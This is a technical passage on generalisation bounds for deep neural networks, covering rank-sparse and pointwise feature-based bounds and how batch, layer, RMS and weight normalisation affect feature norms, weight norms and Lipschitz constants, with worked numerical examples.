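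Here p₀ is the largest norm of an input patch (the part of the image that one filter covers at one position), and p₁ is an upper bound on the norm of the hidden features on the training set. The first weight matrix is at distance a₁ from its reference matrix in the (2,1) norm, and the second is at distance a₂ from its own in the Frobenius norm. The hidden layer has w positions after pooling, and a_* is the largest row norm of the second weight matrix. The last term, p₁a₂/γ, has the same form as BR/γ for a linear classifier.

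For example, with p₀ = 1, a₁ = 10, w = 64, a_* = 1, a₂ = 3 and γ = 1, reducing p₁ from 20 to 10 and changing nothing else lowers K from 197 to 150. The first term stays the same because it depends on the input patches and the later weights. If halving the features also halves the margin, K rises instead.

In a deeper network, measured feature norms appear in both the numerator and the denominator. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, restate the general form of the 2021 bound. The term for each layer before the last multiplies the largest patch norm entering the layer by its weight norm and by the largest value of the ratio

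$$\frac{\text{product of the spectral norms from the next layer up to layer } U}{\text{largest patch norm after layer } U}$$

over all choices of U. At the output, the margin takes the place of the patch norm.

This ratio compares how fast an error could grow with how fast the features actually grow. Suppose every layer has spectral norm 2 and the input patches have norm 1. From the second layer to the ninth, an error can grow by a factor of 256. If the features double at every layer, their norm after the ninth layer is 512, and the ratio is 0.5. If their norm stays at 1, the ratio is 256. Keeping the hidden feature norms constant therefore does not remove the exponential growth unless the spectral norms are also close to 1.

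### Schatten norms and approximate rank

The spectral norm describes only the direction that a matrix stretches most. The Schatten p quasi-norm uses all the singular values μ₁, μ₂, and so on:

$$\lVert W\rVert_{S_p} = \Big(\sum_k \mu_k^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At p = 2 this is the Frobenius norm, and as p grows it approaches the spectral norm. For p below 1 it no longer satisfies the triangle inequality, so it is called a quasi-norm. As p approaches 0, the sum of the μₖᵖ approaches the number of non-zero singular values, which is the rank. For small positive p, the sum acts as a soft rank, because tiny singular values contribute less than large ones.

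For example, suppose a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns has ten singular values of 1 and 990 of 0.01. Its exact rank is 1,000, but it shrinks inputs to 1% of their length along all but ten of its singular directions.

Training a deep network with weight decay can favour such matrices. In a linear network, the weight matrices multiply to a single matrix A. Ledent and colleagues cite a result by Zhen Dai and colleagues (2021) that the smallest sum of squared weights with which L layers can represent A is L times the sum of the singular values of A, each raised to the power 2/L. With two layers, a singular value of 0.01 adds 1% as much to this minimum as a singular value of 1. With ten layers it adds 40% as much, so weight decay pushes small singular values to zero much more strongly in a deep network.

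To use this structure in a bound, Ledent and colleagues split each weight matrix into two parts, the first with the singular values above a threshold τ and the second with the rest. If the Schatten quasi-norm is at most M, at most (M/τ)ᵖ singular values exceed τ, so the first part has low rank and few free parameters. The second part may have full rank, but its squared Frobenius norm is at most τ² times the smaller dimension of the matrix.

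They then cover the first part by counting parameters and the second by its norm. For the example matrix and τ = 0.1, the first part has rank 10 and about 20,000 free parameters instead of a million. The second has a squared Frobenius norm of only 0.099. A higher threshold leaves fewer parameters to count but a larger remainder. For inputs of norm at most R₀ and an accuracy of ε, the best balance gives

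$$\ln(\text{length of the list}) \;\lesssim\; (d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})\left(\frac{M R_0}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2p/(p+2)},$$

up to logarithms, where d_in and d_out are the dimensions of the matrix.

### The rank-sparse bounds

For a whole network, Ledent and colleagues combine these lists layer by layer. If every layer uses the same p and has h inputs and outputs, the leading term is

$$\left(\frac{L}{\gamma}\right)^{\frac{p}{p+2}}\sqrt{\frac{L}{n}}\;\left(R_0\prod_{j=1}^{L}s_j\right)^{\frac{p}{p+2}}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\rho_i^{\frac{2}{p+2}}\,(2h)^{1+\frac{p}{p+2}}\right)^{1/2},$$

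up to constants and logarithms. Here ρᵢ is the soft rank of layer i after dividing its singular values by the largest one. The spectral norms still multiply, but their product now has an exponent of at most 1/2. The theorem holds for all p between 0 and 2 at once, so one can choose p after training and even use a different value for each layer.

| p | Exponent of the spectral product | Factor for a product of 1,024 | Soft rank of the example matrix |
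|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1/5 | 4 | 109 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 10 | 19.9 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 32 | 10.1 |

At p = 0 the product disappears, and the bound counts parameters. At larger p, small singular values count for less, but the product returns, along with a higher power of the width. For ten layers like the example matrix, with R₀ = γ = 1, the best p is about 0.8, which makes this expression just over a third smaller than at p = 0. If the spectral product is 1,024 instead of 1, the best p is 0. If the 990 small singular values were exactly zero, the bound at p = 0 would fall tenfold, a far larger improvement than the best p gives when they are only close to zero.

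The bound is still too large to be useful after the tenfold reduction. For exact rank r, it is of order √(hrL²/n), which is about 4.5, or 450%, for width h = 1,000, rank r = 10, L = 10 layers and n = 50,000 examples. The theorem with explicit constants also multiplies the complexity expression by at least 960 ln n, or about 10,400 for this sample size. Ledent and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are vacuous for large networks without aggressive optimisation of the bound.

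Andrea Pinto and colleagues independently published another bound for low-rank networks in 2025. It contains a constant raised to the power of the depth. Ledent and colleagues estimate that this constant is at least 11, so ten layers would contribute a factor of about 26 billion or more.

A second version of the rank-sparse bounds uses measured feature norms. For each layer, it replaces R₀ and the spectral norms of the earlier layers with the largest feature norm measured at that layer's input. It still multiplies the spectral norms of that layer and all later layers, so it does not measure how much later layers magnify an error.

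Ledent and colleagues compared bounds on fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with three nonlinear hidden layers and widths from 300 to 700. They encouraged low rank by placing four linear layers before each nonlinear one and using the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy at 90% or more. As the width grew, accuracy and the generalisation gap stayed about the same, while the rank-sparse bounds rose more slowly than the others. These networks suit the rank-sparse bounds unusually well, and the comparison leaves out all logarithmic factors.

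Ledent and colleagues trained networks with three convolutional and five fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, and constrained all the spectral norms to 1. With moderate values of p, the bounds grew in proportion to the width from 100 to 300, stayed roughly level up to 700, and rose again from 800 to 1,000. A parameter-counting bound grew in proportion to the width throughout. When they optimised p for the widest network, the convolutional layers often ended up at p = 0. They explain that convolutions have larger spectral norms and already use few parameters.

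The bounds are also limited because they require low-rank weight matrices, whereas most research on deep networks finds low rank in the features. If all the feature vectors entering a layer lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, the weights for directions orthogonal to it do not affect the training outputs, but they can still give the matrix full rank.

### The singular values of the features

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, derive a bound from the features instead. Their starting point is a probability distribution over networks, chosen before seeing the data. The complexity of a trained network is ln(1/π), where π is the probability of the set of all networks whose losses are within a distance ε of its own. For N equally likely functions that are far apart, this is ln N, as in the bound for a finite class. The gap is then at most a constant times

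$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi)}{n}},$$

plus a confidence term. The bound is pointwise because each network has its own complexity, and ε can also differ between networks.

To estimate π, Li and Xu ask how far the weights can move before the outputs change noticeably. They write the change in the outputs as a sum with one term per layer. The term for layer i is the change caused by altering Wᵢ alone, with the earlier layers at their trained weights and the later layers at their altered weights. The altered Wᵢ therefore acts on the trained network's features, and changing it has no effect in directions that these features do not use.

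Put the feature vectors of all n training inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix, and let λₖ be the squares of its singular values. Their sum is n times the squared root-mean-square feature norm. Li and Xu use the individual values. If ω is the norm of all the weights together, the effective dimension of the features is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac12\sum_k \ln\frac{8\,\omega^2\lambda_k}{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

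where the sum includes only directions with ω²λₖ ≥ nε²/2. The full definition also multiplies λₖ by the depth and the squared magnification of the later layers. Up to logarithms, the gap is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{L}(\text{inputs}+\text{outputs of layer } i)\times d_{\text{eff}}(\text{features entering layer } i)}.$$

Two layers with the same feature norms can have very different effective dimensions. Suppose the root-mean-square norm is 20 and 8ω²/ε² is 100. If all the features lie along one direction, λ₁/n is 400 and the effective dimension is ½ ln 40,000 ≈ 5.3. If they spread evenly over 1,000 directions, each λₖ/n is 0.4 and the effective dimension is 500 × ln 40 ≈ 1,844. A bound based only on feature norms would be the same for both layers.

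The effective dimension also grows only logarithmically with the feature norms and with the magnification of the later layers. Li and Xu recover a norm-based bound from their own bound by applying the inequality ln(1 + x) ≤ x in every direction. This inequality is loose when x is large. For example, when x is 1,000,000, ln(1 + x) is only about 13.8.

They show how much this can matter with a network that has a single weight of 1 and no activation function. Every input equals eᵗ, and there are about e⁴ᵗ examples. The norm-based bound is of order eᵗ/√n = e⁻ᵗ. The effective dimension is only of order t, so the pointwise bound is of order √t·e⁻²ᵗ. At t = 5, ignoring constants, the bounds are 0.67% and 0.01%, and their ratio grows exponentially with t. However, both bounds approach zero, and the example doesn't measure the actual gap. It also doesn't contradict the lower bounds for linear classifiers,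 which apply to guarantees that use only the norms, the margins and n. A bound based on counting parameters would already be very effective here, because the network has only one weight.

The theorem that holds without further assumptions includes the average squared features over the whole distribution, which cannot be computed from the training set. Li and Xu also state a version that uses only the training features. It assumes that directions with little variation in the training features also have little variation on new data, and that the other directions do not vary much more on new data than in training. This must hold for all permitted weights simultaneously. It is an open problem whether ordinary regularity conditions on the features imply this assumption, so complexity values computed from training features are not yet guarantees.

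Li and Xu computed such values for seven fully connected networks on MNIST and six ResNets on CIFAR-10. The table shows the smallest and largest network of each type. The parameter-based measure is a standard estimate of the VC dimension.

| Network | Gap (points) | Parameters | Parameter-based measure | Pointwise complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, width 64 | 2.05 | 6.0 million | 930 million | 64 million |
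| Fully connected, width 4,096 | 2.10 | 115 million | 21 billion | 48 million |
| ResNet-20 | 7.52 | 0.27 million | 67 million | 8.8 million |
| ResNet-110 | 5.76 | 1.7 million | 2.7 billion | 2.6 million |

The pointwise complexity falls as the networks grow, because larger networks compress their features more. In the widest fully connected network, the features entering each of the last six layers have an effective rank of 22 or less, out of 4,096 dimensions. But the complexity is below the number of parameters only in that network, the widest of the 13. Dividing the complexity by the number of training images and taking the square root gives about 2,800% for that network and 720% for ResNet-110, before any constants, so the bounds would be vacuous even if the open condition held.

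The pointwise complexity ranks the ResNets by generalisation gap fairly well, with a Kendall's τ of 0.73. But the gap shrinks almost steadily with depth, so any measure that falls with depth would score well. On the fully connected networks τ is only 0.05, compared with 0.24 for the spectral margin bound of Bartlett and colleagues, although the gaps of these seven networks differ by less than 0.6 percentage points. Li and Xu's theorems cover only fully connected networks, so they don't apply to the ResNets, which contain convolutions, residual connections and BN.

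## What normalisation layers do to feature norms and weight norms

Generalisation bounds for deep networks depend on the norm of the features entering each layer, the norm of the layer's weights, and how much later layers magnify its output. Three common normalisation methods divide the features by a number computed from those features, while a fourth, weight normalisation, divides the weights.

### The four methods

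Let z = Wx be the vector of d pre-activations that a weight matrix produces for one input. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced BN and placed it between the weight matrix and the activation function. For unit k it computes

$$y_k = g_k\,\frac{z_k-\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta_k .$$

During training, μₖ and σₖ² are the mean and variance of zₖ over the m examples in the current minibatch, a small random part of the training set. At test time, the layer uses fixed values, usually running averages from training. The gain gₖ and the shift βₖ are learned parameters. The constant ε, typically about 10⁻⁵, prevents division by zero.

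Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, kept the formula but took the mean and variance over the d entries of z for a single example. LN therefore performs the same computation during training and at test time. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction of the mean. With ε included, as *LEMON* (2023), a paper on enlarging trained models, writes it, RMSNorm is

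$$y_k = g_k\,\frac{z_k}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d z_j^2+\varepsilon}} .$$

For example, the vector (1, 2, 3, 6) has mean 3 and standard deviation 1.87. With unit gain and no shift, LN turns it into about (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60), and RMSNorm turns it into about (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70). Both results have length 2, the square root of the number of entries.

Salimans and Kingma (2016), in *Weight Normalization*, write the weight vector of each unit as

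$$w_k = g_k\,\frac{v_k}{\lVert v_k\rVert}$$

and train the length gₖ and the direction vector vₖ separately.

The methods differ in which changes of scale they cancel. Ba and colleagues worked out which ones BN, LN and weight normalisation cancel, and Zhang and Sennrich did the same for RMSNorm. The table holds when BN recomputes its statistics after the change of scale and ε is negligible.

| Change of scale | BN | LN | RMSNorm | Weight normalisation |
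|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights of the layer | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
| The weights of one unit | Cancels | – | – | Cancels |
| All inputs together | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels | – |
| A single input | – | Cancels | Cancels | – |

### Limits on the feature norm

Without gain and shift, the output of LN has squared norm dσ²/(σ² + ε), which is less than d. The same holds for RMSNorm, with the mean square in place of the variance σ². The feature norm is therefore at most √d, which is about 22.6 for d = 512 and 64 for d = 4,096. A ReLU after the normalisation cannot increase it.

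Ignoring ε, RMSNorm without gain divides each vector by its own length and multiplies the result by √d. As with the linear classifier on fixed features, this cannot change the predictions of a bias-free linear classifier or worsen the bound with R. This does not hold for LN, because it subtracts the mean first. With w = (1, 0), the vector (1, 3) scores 1, but subtracting its mean gives (−1, 1), which scores −1.

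A learned gain and shift can raise the limit on the feature norm to the largest gain times √d, plus the length of the shift vector. For d = 512, a gain of 3 on all units raises the limit from 22.6 to 68. Ioffe and Szegedy included the gain and shift in BN so that the layer could reproduce its own input if that were optimal. A function class with bounded feature norms therefore also needs limits on the gains and shifts.

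BN controls the average over the data and not the individual vector. Within a minibatch, the normalised values of one unit add up to zero, and their squares add up to at most m. If one example has the value a, the other m − 1 values add up to −a, so their squares add up to at least a²/(m − 1). Therefore

$$a^2+\frac{a^2}{m-1}\le m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |a|\le\sqrt{m-1}.$$

For m = 128, the limit on a normalised value is about 11.3. Ignoring ε, one example reaches it when the other 127 have identical values. If all 512 units of a layer have their extreme value on the same example, that example's feature norm is about 255, although the root-mean-square norm over the minibatch is still 22.6. In a convolutional layer, BN computes its statistics over all positions of all images, so with 128 images and 32 × 32 positions, a single value can reach 362.

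BN does not limit feature norms at test time, because a new input does not affect the fixed mean and variance. If these are 0 and 1, a pre-activation of 1,000 stays at about 1,000. BN does keep the root-mean-square norm r on the training set at about √d, provided the fixed statistics match that set. LN and RMSNorm limit the maximum norm R. Wei and Ma's bound uses the largest hidden norm on the training set, so BN's control of r does not directly limit that term.

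Weight normalisation limits neither feature norms nor weight norms. If the norm of the input grows tenfold, so does the norm of the pre-activation vector. Salimans and Kingma acknowledge that their method does not fix the scale of the features, so they choose the initial gains and biases to give every pre-activation mean 0 and variance 1 on one minibatch. Training can then change the scale. Weight normalisation coincides with batch normalisation in a single layer whose inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, because the standard deviation of v·x then equals ‖v‖, where v is the weight vector before normalisation.

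### Why a budget on raw weights has no fixed meaning

As in the ResNet18 example, BN cancels any rescaling of the weights before it. If ε is zero, networks with raw hidden weights of norm at most 0.001 can compute exactly the same functions as those with norm at most 1,000. Only the weights after the last normalisation layer have a scale that affects the output.

Using raw weight norms in a classical bound therefore fails in the same way as omitting weight norms. If a network with ten BN layers has memorised random labels, dividing the raw weights of each of these layers by ten reduces the product of their norms by a factor of 10¹⁰ without changing the margins or the test error. This does not contradict the theorems, which cover networks without BN.

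With a positive ε, the cancellation is only approximate. Suppose a pre-activation has variance 1 and ε is 10⁻⁵. Dividing the weights by 10 shrinks the normalised output by about 0.05%, but dividing them by 1,000 shrinks it to about 30% of its former size. A limit on the raw weight norms therefore restricts the network, but very weakly. BN can multiply the weights by up to 1/√ε ≈ 316 at unit gain, so over ten layers the permitted product of norms is 10²⁵ times the product of the raw limits.

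The raw norm depends strongly on the training settings. Changing the length of v does not change the output, so the gradient is always perpendicular to v. Salimans and Kingma use Pythagoras's theorem to show that a plain gradient step of relative length c multiplies the norm of v by √(1 + c²), so without weight decay the norm can only grow. The same argument applies to raw weights before BN. A step of a given size rotates a longer weight vector less, and the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖², where η is the nominal learning rate. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that without weight decay, weight growth cut the effective rate tenfold within 50 epochs, which corresponds to norms about 3.2 times as large. If the norms of ten layers grew by this factor, their product would rise 100,000-fold.

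Weight decay counteracts this growth without making the functions simpler. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) models the balance between the two under stochastic gradient descent. With learning rate η and weight decay of strength λ, the raw norm settles at a level proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4), so the effective learning rate is proportional to √(ηλ). A learning rate of 0.1 with λ = 0.0001 therefore has the same effective rate as a learning rate of 0.01 with λ = 0.001, but gives raw norms 3.2 times as large.

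van Laarhoven also trained a network with four convolutional layers and BN on CIFAR-10 over a grid of values for η and λ. The test error was roughly constant along the lines of equal effective learning rate. Along such a line, the model predicts that the product of the four raw norms can change a hundredfold while the error hardly moves.

LN and RMSNorm remove the effect of the preceding weight matrix's overall scale, but not of the relative scale of its rows. Ba and colleagues point out that this requires the normalisation to come after the weights. If a layer normalises its input and then multiplies it by W, the norm of W still affects the scale of the output.

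### Folding BN into effective weights

Once training has ended and the statistics are fixed, BN is a linear map with a constant added. Ioffe and Szegedy merge the normalisation, the gain and the shift into a single map of this kind. The preceding layer is linear too, so one can go a step further and absorb the map into the weights and bias of each unit:

$$w_k' = \frac{g_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\varepsilon}}\,w_k, \qquad b_k' = \beta_k-\frac{g_k\,\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\varepsilon}} .$$

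For example, suppose a unit has raw weights (3, 4), a pre-activation with mean 2 and standard deviation 10, gain 1 and shift 0. Its effective weights are (0.3, 0.4) and its effective bias is −0.2. If the raw weights become (30, 40), the mean becomes 20 and the standard deviation 100, so the effective weights and bias stay the same.

The result is an ordinary ReLU network with biases. The classical bounds usually assume no biases, but they apply if one treats each bias as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, as in the linear case. The enlarged matrices have norms at least as large as those of the effective weights alone.

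In *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018) pretrained five-layer networks with BN on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels scrambled, then trained them on the true labels. They compared snapshots from each run that had no training errors and about the same training loss. Networks pretrained with more scrambled labels did worse on the test set, and the product of the layers' norms, computed after absorbing BN into the weights, rose with the test loss. The similar training losses make this a fairer comparison than one between networks with very different margins. But all the networks had the same architecture, so the experiment does not show whether the product correctly ranks networks of different depth or width.

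The fixed means and variances depend on the training data, as do the weights. A uniform bound remains valid because it covers every network whose effective weights stay within limits chosen in advance, however training arrived at them. But the training errors and margins in the bound must also be computed with the fixed statistics. In training mode, the output for one image depends on the other images in its minibatch, so the network is not a function of a single input. The standard argument also requires a class that does not depend on the sample, so the class cannot be defined by limits on raw weights with statistics computed from the sample.

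Weight normalisation has effective weights, the vectors wₖ, even during training. The length of each row of the weight matrix is its gain, so the Frobenius norm of the matrix is the length of the gain vector. With 1,024 rows and unit gains, the Frobenius norm is 32, but the spectral norm can range from 1, if the rows are perpendicular, to 32, if they are identical. Fixing the gains therefore fixes the Frobenius norm, which is the norm in the peeling bounds, but leaves the spectral norm largely free.

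A weight-normalised network whose gains can vary freely can represent the same functions as a network with ordinary weights, apart from degenerate cases. In Salimans and Kingma's comparison on CIFAR-10, the test errors were also nearly the same, at 8.46% with weight normalisation and 8.43% without it. Batch normalisation reached 8.05%.

The division in LN and RMSNorm cannot be folded into fixed weights, because the divisor changes with each input. The centring in LN can be folded into a preceding linear layer by subtracting the average row of the weight matrix from every row. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) uses this to replace LN with RMSNorm wherever LN directly follows a linear layer. The subtraction is a projection, so it never increases the spectral norm of the weight matrix. Bounds must treat the remaining division as a separate function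 with its own Lipschitz constant.

### How much a normalisation layer magnifies changes

At test time, the Jacobian of BN is a diagonal matrix with entries gₖ/√(σₖ² + ε). Its spectral norm is the largest absolute value among these entries, as *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) states. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025), which argues that normalisation reduces a network's Lipschitz constant exponentially, instead gives this norm as the Euclidean norm of the vector of entries. For 512 equal entries, that is 22.6 times the correct value.

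The product of the spectral norms of BN and the raw weights can be much larger than the spectral norm of the effective weights, which are the raw weights after BN rescales them. Suppose a layer has two units with perpendicular weight vectors of lengths 10 and 0.1, and uncorrelated inputs with variance 1. The units' pre-activations have standard deviations 10 and 0.1, so BN multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. The raw weight matrix and BN both have spectral norm 10, so the product is 100. But the effective weight vectors are still perpendicular and both have length 1, so the effective spectral norm is 1.

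For LN with unit gain, *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) derives the Jacobian

$$J = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}\left(I-\frac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}-\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}\,uu^{\top}\right),$$

where **1** is the vector of ones and u is the direction of the centred input. Adding the same number to every entry has no effect, and stretching the centred input has almost none. LN magnifies changes in all other directions by 1/√(σ² + ε), which is its spectral norm when d is at least 3. With gains, the spectral norm is at most the largest gain times this factor.

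With ε = 10⁻⁵, the magnification is 0.1 for an input with standard deviation 10 and about 95 for one with standard deviation 0.01. It reaches its maximum of 1/√ε, or about 316, when all entries of the input are equal. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* adds ε to the sum of squares instead of the mean of squares, which makes the maximum larger by a factor of √d.

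LN can greatly magnify small changes to a vector even when the vector's norm is large. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example (100, 100, 100), which has a large norm but no spread. LN magnifies small changes to it by a factor of 316, whereas RMSNorm scales them by only 0.01 because it divides by the root mean square. A short vector can be harmless for LN if its entries differ enough.

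LN can therefore cap the feature norm at √d and still allow a 316-fold magnification in every layer. A worst-case bound must multiply these factors unless it excludes inputs with little spread. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers both options in its norm-based bound, assuming either a minimum length for every vector entering a normalisation layer or a Lipschitz constant that depends on ε.

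### A floor under the effective spectral norms

BN also prevents the effective weights from being very small, because normalisation gives every pre-activation a variance of 1. The following calculation shows what this implies for the product of the spectral norms. It assumes a fully connected ReLU network without residual connections, in which every layer has d units, unit gain and no shift. It also neglects ε and assumes that each normalised pre-activation has a standard normal distribution over the training data.

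After the ReLU, such a feature has a mean square of 1/2 and a mean of 1/√(2π). Its variance is therefore

$$\frac12-\frac1{2\pi}=\frac12\left(1-\frac1\pi\right)\approx 0.34,$$

a value that *Normalization Propagation* (2016) builds into a normalisation method that needs no batch statistics. The d features entering the next layer have a total variance of 0.34d, and the effective weights must turn them into d pre-activations with a total variance of d. A matrix with spectral norm s multiplies the total variance by at most s², so

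$$s^2\cdot\frac12\left(1-\frac1\pi\right)d\;\ge\; d, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s\ge\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{\pi-1}}\approx 1.71 .$$

Over twenty layers that each receive such features, the product of the effective spectral norms is at least 1.71²⁰, or about 47,000. This bound holds even if the features are correlated, because the argument uses only the variance of each unit. Random weights typically give norms well above the minimum of 1.71 per layer. If the weights are Gaussian and the features are nearly uncorrelated, the norm is about twice the minimum, or 3.4 per layer.

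If all units in a layer share the same gain, the floor for that layer is 1.71 times its gain divided by the previous layer's gain. In the product over layers, the gains cancel except for the first and last, so lowering the gain in every layer does not lower the overall floor. The widths cancel in the same way, although their ratios enter through a square root. A positive shift does lower the floor, because it keeps more of the ReLUs active. With a shift of 2, each feature has a variance of 0.96 and the floor over twenty layers is only about 1.5, but the network is almost linear.

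In an ordinary network, a large product of spectral norms does not loosen the bound if the margins are equally large. Under the assumptions above, BN allows the product to grow without the margins growing. The root-mean-square feature norm is √(d/2) in every hidden layer, or 16 for d = 512, while each additional layer multiplies the product by at least 1.71. The ReLU and the subtraction of the mean remove the variance that the weights add. If the last layer and the margins stay the same, a bound based on the product therefore grows exponentially with depth.

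### Exploding gradients at initialisation

Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, found related exponential growth in the gradients. They studied fully connected networks with random weights in the limit of infinite width, where averages over the units follow exact equations. In a ReLU network with BN and large minibatches, the squared norm of the gradient grows by a factor of π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.467 per layer back towards the input. With minibatches of eight, their formula gives a factor of 1.79.

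The factor 1.467 is exactly half the minimum of s² in the floor calculation because, on average, half the ReLUs are inactive for a given input, and an inactive ReLU passes on no change. The square root of 1.467 is 1.21, which *Normalization Propagation* also gives for the singular values of a layer's Jacobian. Over twenty layers, the gradient norm grows by a factor of about 46. The product of the effective spectral norms is at least 47,000, about a thousand times larger, because it is calculated as if every ReLU were active.

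The factor of 46 applies to a typical direction, so the Jacobian's spectral norm may be larger. But bounds that use Jacobians evaluated at the data can be tighter because some ReLUs are inactive, and the floor does not rule out the smaller leading term that Wei and Ma measured with BN.

At least at initialisation, the result of Yang and colleagues contradicts Ioffe and Szegedy's conjecture that BN might bring the singular values of the layer Jacobians close to 1. Ioffe and Szegedy considered a linear map J between two normalised layers whose features are uncorrelated with variance 1, which requires JJᵀ = I. A ReLU between the layers removes part of the variance, and the weights must restore it. For networks without an activation function, Yang and colleagues find a growth factor of (m − 2)/(m − 3) for minibatches of size m, which approaches 1 as m increases. They prove that the factor exceeds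 1 for every non-constant activation function that satisfies their symmetry assumption.

In experiments on MNIST, this gradient growth prevented ReLU networks with BN and more than about 50 layers from training, whatever the minibatch size. Shallower networks trained despite the initial explosion because the gradients became much more even across layers after a single step. The huge first gradients had enlarged the raw weights, and larger raw weights before BN receive smaller gradients.

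Rescaling the raw weights leaves the effective weights unchanged, so this correction does not lower the floor. Training can still change the directions of the weights and make the pre-activations less Gaussian. The factor of 1.467 therefore need not hold in a trained network, and the floor of 1.71 holds only if its assumptions do. Neither figure applies directly to residual networks, where part of the signal bypasses the weights.

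## Arguments that normalisation tightens the guarantee

Normalisation layers limit or stabilise feature norms, but in plain ReLU networks with BN the product of the effective spectral norms can still grow exponentially with depth. Than nevertheless argues that normalisation makes the guaranteed error exponentially smaller. The argument has four steps:

1. Without normalisation, the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network can be as large as the product of its spectral norms.
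2. A normalisation layer divides its input by a standard deviation, which divides the Lipschitz constant by the same number.
3. In trained networks, these standard deviations are far above 1.
4. An error bound that contains the Lipschitz constant therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of normalisation layers.

### From the Lipschitz constant to an error bound

Than proves step 1 with a network in which every weight matrix is a multiple aᵢ of the identity, padded with zeros or cut off where the widths differ. If all layers have the same width, the network computes a₁a₂⋯a_L·ReLU(x), and its Lipschitz constant is the product of the aᵢ. Than treats a large Lipschitz constant as a sign of excessive capacity and a risk of overfitting. But this network only sets negative inputs to zero and scales the rest, so it is one of the simplest functions in the class. A larger multiple also enlarges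 the margins, so the Lipschitz constant alone does not show whether a classifier is complex.

For step 2, let Nᵢ be the Lipschitz constant of the normalisation layer that follows weight matrix i. The network's Lipschitz constant is then at most the product of all the sᵢNᵢ. If a BN layer divides every unit by about σᵢ, Nᵢ is about 1/σᵢ and the bound is about the product of the ratios sᵢ/σᵢ.

The error bound in step 4 divides the input space into N regions, chosen before seeing the data. Suppose that T of the regions contain training examples and that region k contains nₖ of them. Let λₖ be the average distance between a training example in region k and a new input from the same region, and let Λₖ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss on that region. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

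$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + \sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\lambda_k\Lambda_k + g,$$

$$g=(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2N/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2T\ln(2N/\delta)}{n}.$$

The test loss is the average of the expected losses in the regions, weighted by the regions' probabilities. Replacing these probabilities with the observed shares nₖ/n adds at most g to the error bound. Replacing the expected loss in a region with its training loss adds at most the average difference in loss between a new input and a training example there, which is at most λₖΛₖ. The proof does not compare the trained network with other networks, so the bound does not require Rademacher complexity or a limit on the weight norms.

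Than derives this bound from a theorem in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024). The theorem uses the average difference in loss itself instead of λₖΛₖ. An older bound by Xu and Mannor used the largest difference in any region. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, one region with both a correct and an incorrect prediction makes this difference 1 and the bound vacuous. Than and colleagues show that this happens even to the best possible classifier when the classes overlap, and averaging avoids the problem.

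To bring normalisation into the bound, Than replaces every local constant Λₖ with the product of the sᵢNᵢ, multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the network's output. This loses the theorem's main advantage, because a trained network may magnify changes much less near real images than the product allows.

### The measurements on CIFAR-10

Than trained three networks on CIFAR-10: the convolutional networks ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B3, and a fully connected ReLU network with ten layers and 512 units in each hidden layer. Training lasted 100 epochs and used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, minibatches of 128 and weight decay of 10⁻⁴. The input images had length at most 1.

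The pre-activation variances started small and grew during training, in some layers even after the training error was almost zero. The weight norms also grew. For ResNet18, Than reports a product of weight norms of order 10⁵⁰ and a product of the factors 1/σᵢ of about 10⁻²⁵ over the 20 BN layers. If all 20 layers contributed equally, each would have a weight norm of about 316 and a standard deviation of about 18.

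Multiplying the two figures gives an upper limit of 10²⁵ on the network's Lipschitz constant. If the loss has Lipschitz constant 1 as a function of the output, the bound can fall below 100% only if the average distance λ is below 10⁻²⁵. CIFAR-10 stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. If all images are scaled by the same factor to have length at most 1, two images that differ by one level in one value are about 7 × 10⁻⁵ apart. The Lipschitz term therefore exceeds 10²⁰ for any partition whose regions contain mostly distinct images, and the reduction from 10⁵⁰ to 10²⁵ guarantees nothing about the error.

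### Equal raw weights and unequal networks

The size of the reduction is also an unreliable measure of BN's effect, because the standard deviations grow with the raw weights. If we multiply the raw weights before each of the 20 BN layers by 10, the product of the weight norms rises from 10⁵⁰ to 10⁷⁰, and the factor due to BN falls from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁴⁵. The network still computes practically the same function and the limit is still 10²⁵, although the reduction due to BN is now 10²⁰ times as large.

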